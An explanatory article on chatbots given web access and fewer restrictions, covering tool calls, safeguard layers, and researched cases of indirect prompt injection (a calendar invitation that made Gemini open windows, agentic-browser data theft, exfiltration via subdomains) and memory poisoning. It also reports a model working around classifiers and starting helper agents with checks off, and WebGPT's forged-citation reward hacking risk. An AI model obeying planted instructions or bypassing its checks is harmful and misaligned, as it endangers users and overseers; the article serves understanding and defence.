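# Giving a chatbot web access and fewer restrictions: how far it can reach into the physical world, and what can go wrong

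## What changes when a chatbot gets web access and fewer restrictions?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models with an interface for conversation. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. The model itself can only produce text. That text affects the world when someone reads it and acts on it, or when other software carries it out.

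Web access adds software that lets the chatbot fetch live pages and, in many products, log in, fill in forms and send messages. With fewer restrictions, the chatbot will attempt more of what people ask for. A company can make either change without the other, and most of the confusion about "unrestricted AI on the internet" comes from treating them as one.

### How a tool call works

Developers connect a model to the web through tools. They give the model a list of operations, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes, and the model can then write a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*.

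Suppose a user supplies the address of an article and asks for its main argument. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* has a worked example of this case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model writes a request with two parts, the name of the fetch tool and the address to open.
3. Software on Anthropic's servers opens the address and extracts the text.
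4. The same software places that text in the context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it writes its next words.
5. The model continues from there. It either answers the user or writes another tool call, and then steps 2 to 4 repeat.

An average web page adds about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) to the context, and a research paper PDF adds about 125,000. A language model that repeats this loop for many steps with little or no human input is an agent.

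The loop stays the same whatever the tool does. Anthropic publishes standard tools for searching the web, running commands on a computer, editing files and controlling a browser or a whole desktop, but most tool calls go to tools that developers have written themselves. The model receives the developer's description of such a tool and the result of each call, but never the tool's code. A request to unlock a door can therefore have exactly the same form as a request to look up the weather. How far a chatbot can reach depends on what people have connected to its tools.

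Step 4 also creates a risk of prompt injection. With a stranger's web page in the same context as the user's instructions, the model can follow text planted in the page as if the user had written it.

### Reading and acting

A chatbot with web access can read, which means fetching pages, or act, which means changing something at the other end, for instance by submitting a form or sending a message. Some products make this distinction visible to their users. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes an extension for Google's Chrome browser that OpenAI updated on 15 October 2026. In its Chat mode, ChatGPT gathers information from the user's open tabs. In its Work mode, it also clicks, types and submits in those tabs, typically on sites where the user has already signed in, so it has the account owner's rights. Anthropic's *Get started with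 Claude in Chrome* explains that the company's own extension needs one browser permission to read the text of pages and another to click and type.

A chatbot that only reads web pages can still send private data out, because fetching a page means sending its address to the site, and that address can include other information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of a page that manipulates a model into loading an address on the attacker's site with private data, such as the user's email address, added to the end. The attacker then reads the data in the site's logs. The user may not notice, because loading an embedded image or a link preview in the background triggers the same kind of request.

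Fetching a page can also change things on the site itself. Browsers retrieve pages with GET requests and usually submit data with other types, such as POST. Under web standards, a GET request should have no side effects, but many sites break this rule. According to a LessWrong commentary on *WebGPT*, an early browsing model, browser developers became wary of preloading links because it had caused users to log themselves out, delete files or ban people.

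Both companies have therefore limited plain fetching. OpenAI lets an agent load an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web has already recorded it, since OpenAI reasons that a public address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. A list of trusted sites would not have been enough, because a trusted site can forward the request to an untrusted one. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results, so Claude cannot compose its own. Anthropic warns, correctly, that some risk remains. Willison (2026) reported in July, in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, that Ayush Paul had found a hole in this design. An ordinary Claude chat can leak secrets because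 it holds memories of the user's past conversations and has a tool that contacts outside sites.

### What "learning from the web" can mean

When a chatbot reads a live page during a conversation, the text is added to its context and shapes the answers that follow, but it does not change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that José Hernández-Orallo, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, described the system as "frozen" and without memory. A new conversation with such a system starts without anything it read in the last one.

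Saved memory removes part of that limit, because the software stores notes from earlier sessions and adds them to the context later. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the coding agent Codex can use relevant saved memories while it works in the browser if the memory setting is on.

Later training is the only one of these routes that changes the model itself, and it uses a separate system to collect web pages. OpenAI's guide to its web crawlers distinguishes GPTBot, which collects pages that may be used in training, from ChatGPT-User, which opens pages in response to a user's question. A website's owner can block GPTBot with a file called robots.txt, but its rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Training is also slow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models and their safety tests, is dated 1 September and lists June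 as the end of their knowledge. A false claim on a web page can therefore affect a conversation immediately, but it lasts beyond that conversation only if it is saved to memory or included in the training data.

### Three layers of restrictions

The first restriction is in the model itself, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. A user can sometimes get round this training with an input called a jailbreak. The developer can also leave the training out. Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version of its model, without any safeguards, and gives outside testers versions with and without the training against harmful behaviour.

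Filters sit outside the model. A separate model, called a classifier, checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went automatically to an older, less capable model. Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The September models use the same arrangement, with identical weights. A company can therefore relax a filter for particular accounts without changing the model. Doing so also leaves the first layer, the model's own refusals, in place. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about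 as often as other recent Claude models.

The remaining layer is permissions, which govern what the surrounding software will carry out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. During 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. It also reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Actions can therefore still be checked when no person approves them, but a comparison with inattentive users doesn't show whether the classifier is as good as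 an attentive person.

Companies also set different permissions for the same actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, account creation and permanent deletions as prohibited, even if the user allows them. ChatGPT can make a purchase or deletion once the user confirms it, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

The model can also sometimes get around these layers. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

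### The four combinations

A chatbot may or may not have web access, and its restrictions may be ordinary or relaxed, which gives four situations. Restrictions are "relaxed" if at least one of the layers is weaker than in the ordinary product.

| | Usual restrictions | Relaxed restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **No live web access** | The chatbot writes text for a reader and refuses some requests. Its effects depend on what the reader does. | The chatbot also writes text that the ordinary product would withhold. Its effects still depend on the reader. |
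| **Live web access** | The chatbot reads current pages and, in many products, acts on websites within set permissions. Hostile pages can reach it, and data can leave through it. | The chatbot attempts more of what users ask or hostile pages plant, and fewer checks stand between its request and the website. |

The lower row includes both chatbots that only fetch pages and chatbots that operate a signed-in browser, and the right-hand column groups jailbreaks, missing filters and unattended agents. A result for one case in a cell may therefore not hold for the others.

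An early test came close to combining web access with fewer restrictions. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, was among the experts OpenAI hired to attack GPT-4 before its release, while the company was still adjusting the model's behaviour. He told Murgia that he had used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Plug-ins then gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Without outside sources, the model could propose a molecule but could not look up a supplier. The test demonstrated a capability and was not a case of physical harm, and the plug-ins supplied selected sources rather than the whole open web.

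### Routes from text to physical events

A chatbot's output can become a physical event by four main routes:

- **Connected devices:** software that accepts commands over a network can turn a tool call into a switched-on heater or an open lock.
- **Robots and laboratory machines:** a model can write instructions that a robot arm or an automated chemistry bench carries out.
- **Industrial equipment:** pumps, valves and turbines run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers of physical plant, often behind interlocks, which are safeguards that prevent a dangerous state whatever the software commands.
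- **People:** a reader can follow the chatbot's advice, and a worker can fill an order or do a job that the chatbot has placed online.

A chatbot without web access can affect the physical world only through the people who talk to it, and web access lets it also approach people who never started a conversation with it.

### From WebGPT to ordinary products

OpenAI's researchers discussed the dangers of live web access before ChatGPT existed. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an earlier language model, to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of its situation, including part of the current page, and replied with one command from a short list: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage and a few others. Software executed the command and the cycle repeated, with only the summary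 carried over. The researchers collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and used about 5,500 of the comparisons only for evaluation. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

In the main example from the paper's short section on the risks of live access, a model that could submit web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. It could learn to do this without a human demonstration, a user's request, or an attacker. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and here the score came from a second model that predicted which answers, references included, people would prefer. A forged reference could raise that score, so if the model happened to try this, training would probably reinforce it.

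Nakano and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk from WebGPT as very low, because the browser could only send searches to Microsoft's Bing and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to break out of those limits. They did not expect models to stay that weak. They wrote that as models became more capable, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training, and should set tripwire tests, which are traps that expose exploitative behaviour early. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that even following links "can have side-effects".

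ChatGPT got its first tools on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced them as "eyes and ears" for a language model. The company's own browsing plugin could make only GET requests, so it couldn't submit forms, and its code plugin ran programs in an isolated environment with no internet connection. Plugins from other firms could do more. The one from Zapier, a service that links applications, gave ChatGPT access to some 5,000 apps, including Gmail, as New Atlas' *ChatGPT can now access the internet and run the code it writes* reported. The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad (2023), pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code tool off from the internet for safety while a partner's plugin offered more than 50,000 actions. His point holds, because limiting one tool does little if the chatbot has another tool without that limit.

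OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. Dan Hendrycks, another GPT-4 tester, warned Murgia of a world with humans "out of the loop", in which a chatbot might get into someone's bank account or send the police to their house. These were test findings and forecasts at that stage, not incidents. Anthropic connected its model to Zapier about a week after OpenAI's announcement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, OpenAI's decision had probably added to the pressure to move quickly.

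The first problem with general browsing was that it bypassed paywalls and privacy settings. OpenAI withdrew it for this reason soon after release and brought it back in autumn 2023, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a later product with wider powers, describes safeguards added because the agent had access to a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer, and would reach more users. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT. It announced the browser's closure nine months later, as Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) reported, but moved its abilities into ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026).

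By late 2026, neither of the reasons for calm in the WebGPT paper applies to the ordinary product. Agents work for hours on large tasks, and filling in forms is a selling point. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT reading an internal dashboard or completing a form on sites where the user is already signed in. The October extension is free to download on every ChatGPT plan, though Rijo could not establish whether every plan includes control of tabs. OpenAI's browsing software had no way to submit a form in 2021 and 2023, but now a user who doesn't want a form submitted has to say so. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts for the extension, for example, asks ChatGPT to fill out an event registration and stop before submitting.

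## How can a web page give orders to the chatbot that reads it?

A stranger can plant instructions in a web page, and a chatbot that reads the page may obey them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the chatbot. A successful attacker can use whatever tools and accounts the user has connected to the chatbot, which can include the controls for the heating.

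### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens and predicts how it continues. The developer's instructions, the user's message and the text of a fetched page are all part of that sequence. Chat software marks where each part begins and ends, such as the boundary between a tool's result and the user's next turn. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the architecture stops the model from following an instruction in the page's text. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a page's, which usually works, but clever wording can sometimes get around this training.

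Older software can avoid the problem by keeping commands and data apart. A well-written database program receives the command and the customer's name through separate channels, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the program stores it as a name and doesn't run it. A language model receives instructions and web pages through the same channel. The chatbot also can't simply ignore all instructions in web pages, because users often want it to follow them, such as when a page explains how to install a program. The model has to work out whose purpose an instruction serves, and in an attack, the attacker wrote part of the text it relies on.

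Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a model's attacker was its user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a chatbot retrieves text, a stranger can attack it remotely, and they compared processing an untrusted page to running an untrusted program. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Text invisible to a human visitor still affected the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser.

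Their list of delivery routes is still useful. An attacker can plant text on a public page and push it up the search rankings, send it by email, trick users into pasting it themselves, or hide it in an image. For a robot, that image can be a sign in front of its camera. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one. The attacker may only need to state a goal, because a capable model can work out the steps. Most of the harms they described in 2023 were digital, such as data theft, fraud and disinformation.

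### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that the same weakness could move things in a home. They attacked three products built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needed an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address. In the smart-home version, the attack ran as follows:

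1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini fetches the calendar, and the title enters the context along with the real appointments.
4. The victim replies with "thanks" or another everyday word.
5. Gemini calls the tool for Google Home, which opens the windows, switches on the boiler or turns on the lights.

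The researchers worded the titles to look like the end of the calendar data followed by new instructions. This faked the boundary the model relies on to tell data from instructions.

Step 4 was necessary because of how Google had built the assistant. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands tasks to specialised agents for email, calendar, home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent's context stays private. The calendar agent therefore could not reach the boiler, even after reading a malicious title, but its output went back to the orchestrator, which could. The planted text contained an instruction to wait for the user's next message, and when it came, the orchestrator called the home agent as if the user had asked for it. This one-turn delay got the attack past a rule meant to stop one agent from setting off another. The security researcher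 Johann Rehberger had already used a delayed trigger against Gemini's saved memory.

Nassi and colleagues described 14 scenarios in five classes, and rated the risk of each.

| Threat class | What the attacker does | Scenarios, with risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes what the assistant tells the user in one session | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
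| Long-term memory poisoning | Plants an instruction that lasts into later sessions | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the tool that fetched the planted text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gets a different agent to act | Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video over Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

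The authors based their claims about phishing, disinformation and the worm on their other experiments or on Rehberger's work, and didn't describe testing these attacks themselves. They rated ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) high or worse. Their abstract gives 73%, possibly because they counted the calendar and email versions of the Zoom attack separately.

A scenario's impact rating is the worst grade it gets on any of four scales: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the victim's involvement. The calendar attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The label therefore describes how easy the attack is for someone who wants to try it, not how often anyone tries.

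The physical scenarios were also milder than the word "critical" suggests. Opening the windows was rated "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident, but "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in. The boiler and the lights were rated "moderate" for safety. The researchers reserved the top safety rating for life-threatening outcomes, such as hijacking a moving car, and gave it to none of the 14 scenarios. They ran every experiment on their own accounts and devices, so they could demonstrate physical effects without harming anyone.

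Some victims would be harder to reach than others, because Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear from anyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. A stricter setting blocks strangers but does little against a former friend or a spouse, and several of the attackers the researchers had in mind were people the victim knew.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement included in the paper, Google listed three main changes: more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, including device control; stricter handling of suspicious links; and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said it had deployed these before the findings became public and had tested them by rerunning the original attacks and many variations.

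Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. The word is accurate in the sense that there are no known victims. Nassi and colleagues listed the small number of attacks in the wild among the reasons companies tend to treat the danger as low.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the fixes help. The researchers estimated that a full set of defences similar, but not identical, to Google's would cut the likelihood score from 2.5 to about 1.2 and lower the windows scenario from critical to medium. They did not measure this but assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. VentureBeat compared four companies in June 2026 and found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, so the main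 evidence that the repaired assistant resists such attacks is Google's own unpublished testing.

### Why browsers make the problem larger

A calendar title reaches one person, but a browser agent reads pages from anyone, often in a session where the user is signed in to a bank, an email account and a shop.

Browsers have long protected such sessions with the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly one website, and the policy prevents code from one origin from reading or changing the content of another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank's page in another. An agent that can see and click everything the user can is able to bypass this barrier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They concluded that in several of these browsers, the policy now protects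 users only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

In their example, the attacker's page displays a second, sensitive site inside a frame. The outer page normally cannot read the frame's contents. When the user asks the agent for a summary, planted text tells it to include the framed content and type the summary into a form on the page. The form then submits itself. The researchers completed this theft on OpenAI's Atlas browser in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so the theft could work there if an injection succeeded. The sensitive site must also allow other sites to frame it and have lenient cookie settings, which rules out some targets. The attack can also run in reverse, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page around it.

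The companies disagreed about how serious this was. Roesner and Kohlbrenner said Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end injection attack, and Anthropic had not answered by publication. The researchers particularly warned users about Claude for Chrome, because a browser extension can insert its own code into pages. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that these are "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines".

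*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a range of such attacks that the firm carried out on real products. It did not name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure. According to its analysis, the harm an injection can do depends on what else the agent can do. An injection on its own can only make the agent tell the user something false. If the agent can also send requests to outside sites, the attacker can collect the contents of the chat. If it can read the user's signed-in accounts as well, the attacker can collect their contents too. In one test, the injection was in a private Instagram message, and when the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent sent the names of contacts to the attacker. In another, the agent silently signed the user in to an account that the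 attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

Lists of approved sites did not reliably stop the leaks. Trail of Bits got data out by having the agent look up non-existent subdomains of an approved site. The lookup itself sent the stolen data across the network.

These weaknesses remained after the spring updates. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

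### Defences aimed at injection

Developers first train the model on known attacks and reward it for ignoring them. They also use spotlighting, which tells the model to put the user's and developer's instructions ahead of anything on a page. These methods have made attacks much harder, but the model still reads its instructions and the page as a single stream of text.

Filters check incoming text for attacks. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, inspect a tool's result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Chrome runs a similar classifier on every page its agent sees. Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this classifier cannot catch everything. A filter has to recognise an attack from its wording, which the attacker can keep changing.

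Isolation instead limits what a hijacked agent can reach. Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy to the agent. An agent that has read nothing from outside may contact any site. Once it has read from one site, it may contact only that site, and once it has read from two or more, it may contact none, since nobody can tell which of them influenced the output. This simple rule would stop most of the thefts described above, but also much of what people want from an agent. It forbids Parker's example of a normal task, which is collecting ingredients from one site and filling a shopping cart on another.

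Google chose a looser version for Chrome. For each task, a separate gatekeeper decides which sites the agent may read and on which of those it may also click and type. The gatekeeper never sees the content of untrusted pages, so those pages cannot directly influence it. Google started with a simpler form that restricts only where the agent may click and type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner began their tests less than two months after Parker's post and still found the preconditions for an attack in Chrome with Gemini, although they did not complete one there.

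A fourth defence compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a second model, reviews every step before it happens and can veto it. It sees only a description of the action and none of the page's text, so an attacker can't address it directly. This kind of check seems well suited to the Gemini case, because a user who says "thanks" for a list of appointments hasn't asked to open a window. It is weaker when the malicious action resembles the task. If the user wants to buy a shirt and the injection picks a dishonest seller, the description may look fine.

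Nassi and colleagues suggested another form of the same check, which runs the request once with the outside data and once without it, then asks the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. This would have exposed the boiler attack. It would also interrupt many legitimate tasks, because users who ask a chatbot to read a page usually want the content to affect what it does next.

### What the published success rates measure

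The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked across many models. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their makers offer them, so this difference does not appear to favour Claude. The harms that the card lists for this benchmark are stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments, and it is unclear how far the rates apply to locks and boilers.

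Browsing was harder. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 environments, with ten attempts by professional attackers in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and 11 environments had at least one success. Under the same conditions, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded when auto mode's classifier was added to the probes. Anthropic gives no browser figure for the probes alone, which is the setup users get when they leave auto mode off.

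More capable models were not always safer in this test. Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of unprotected browser attempts, while Sonnet 5, a less capable model, failed in 0.93%.

OpenAI published its own numbers in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained got Sol to follow a user's message over higher-priority instructions about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, pages and files succeeded far more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra variant and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the order was reversed: the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A model's rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, and neither test measures the probability of a real breach.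 Both companies have released newer models since.

### Why a low rate adds up

An attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 63% in a hundred attempts and 95% in three hundred.

Real attempts are not independent, so measured results differ from the formula's predictions. The table compares the two for four models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from a February 2026 VentureBeat report, and the rest from the Opus 5 system card.

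| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, measured | At least one success, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
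| Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) | 66% |

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success in every row, but by less than the formula predicts, because successes cluster in a few scenarios. In the last row, all of the roughly 15 successes among 2,800 attempts came from a single scenario, and the other 13 scenarios had none in 200 attempts each. An attacker can therefore succeed repeatedly on a weak task but gains little from retrying a well-defended one. The average success rate hides this difference, so the share of scenarios with at least one success is often more useful.

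In some respects, these tests are easier for attackers than real conditions. Attackers could tune their text against the test scenarios and try hundreds of times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But in the coding test, the attacking software had learned to attack earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5, so the result may look better than it would against a determined attacker.

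Clustering is less reassuring when one attack reaches many victims. If text planted on a popular page hijacked 0.2% of the agents that read it, 100,000 visits would produce an average of about 200 hijacked sessions, whether or not the attempts were independent. The attacker doesn't need to hijack any particular person's agent. The provider's best hope is to notice the page early and block it for everyone.

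Even if no attack succeeds in a test, one may succeed later. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection in the browser, but recalled that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. If the 129 environments were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of situations, at a 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and the next attacker may know a trick that the testers did not. Willison (2026) made this last point in June about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He thought that the labs' training was making these attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying any system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

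## What goes wrong when a chatbot keeps what it reads on the web?

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the conversation it arrived in, unless the chatbot's software saves it to memory or a developer trains a new model on the page that contained it. In a poisoning attack, someone plants false or malicious text where a model will store it, retrieve it later or learn from it.

An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Some users fed it racist and abusive language, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Tay was soon posting such language to everyone. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Strangers can't normally change today's models that directly, but a chatbot with saved memory can still carry harmful text into later conversations, usually for one user at a time.

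### How planted text gets into memory and out again

Saved memories are short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian". In some products, the chatbot writes the notes through a tool call. In others, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. When the user starts a new conversation, the software adds all the notes, or only those that seem relevant, to the context. Document retrieval is similar. A company's chatbot searches a store of manuals or emails and adds the best matches to the context.

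An attack therefore succeeds only if the system stores the planted text, retrieves it later, and then acts on it. By the last step, the original page is gone and the stranger's sentence is listed among the things the user supposedly said.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step separately. Their attacker controlled only a document or page that the user asked the chatbot to read, not the chatbot's memory or the later conversation. The researchers used an automated search to produce a reusable template that could carry any false memory, and tried it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or style of conversation, and in the other 200 it concerned actions. One possible false memory is that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address, which would send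 the attacker every later export.

| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false instruction about actions | Acted on such an instruction in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

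The storage rates are for models that write their own notes. With a separate memory program, every one of them was lower.

The last column covers only false memories that the system had already stored and retrieved. The overall chance that it acts on a false instruction is lower, because it is the product of the rates for all three steps. Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the false instructions, retrieved 94% of planted ones for related tasks and acted on 60% of those, which gives an overall chance of about 4%. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the steps, the success rate ranged from 3% to 66% across the models in related agent tasks and was at most 5% in unrelated ones.

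A false memory works best when it looks like useful background for the user's request, so an attacker can reword it to seem more relevant. Many systems convert notes and requests into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieve the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. The researchers had a model propose rewordings and kept the one with the highest average similarity to a set of questions the user might ask.

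The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. But they chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the weakness exists in real products, but not how common it is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

### What happens over many sessions

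*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted instruction for longer. The researchers added it to one tool result in an agent's first session, then had the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks for up to 34 more sessions. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the planted instruction in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. When the researchers tuned the instruction's wording to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

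The memory's design made a large difference. Mem0 condenses each session into short facts, which left no trace of the instruction in about 39% of the runs with untuned wording. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but returned it in only a third of later sessions, because its search returns brief statements about how things are related and can leave out the original text.

The planted text also spread. An agent that obeys the instruction may store a record that it did. The next search can then return both the original note and the record, which makes the instruction look like an established habit. Deleting the original note may not be enough.

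The attack weakened when the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The agent then followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and with one memory system it never did. But the runs were long, so with the Memora system 45% of them still included at least one such session. Tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the danger of any single request. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier attack, whose inventors reported storing over 95% of their planted records but worked largely in idealised conditions.

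In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of answers towards the attacker's target. Memories from tool results or other agents did more damage than those from the user, and web pages reach the model as tool results. Agents can also pass text to one another outside any memory system, for instance by leaving notes on a public website.

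### Attempts by real companies

Some businesses already try to influence chatbots' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that attempted this. Most were behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opens the visitor's chatbot with a prefilled message that asks for a summary and tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, training a model to distrust web pages does little to prevent this.

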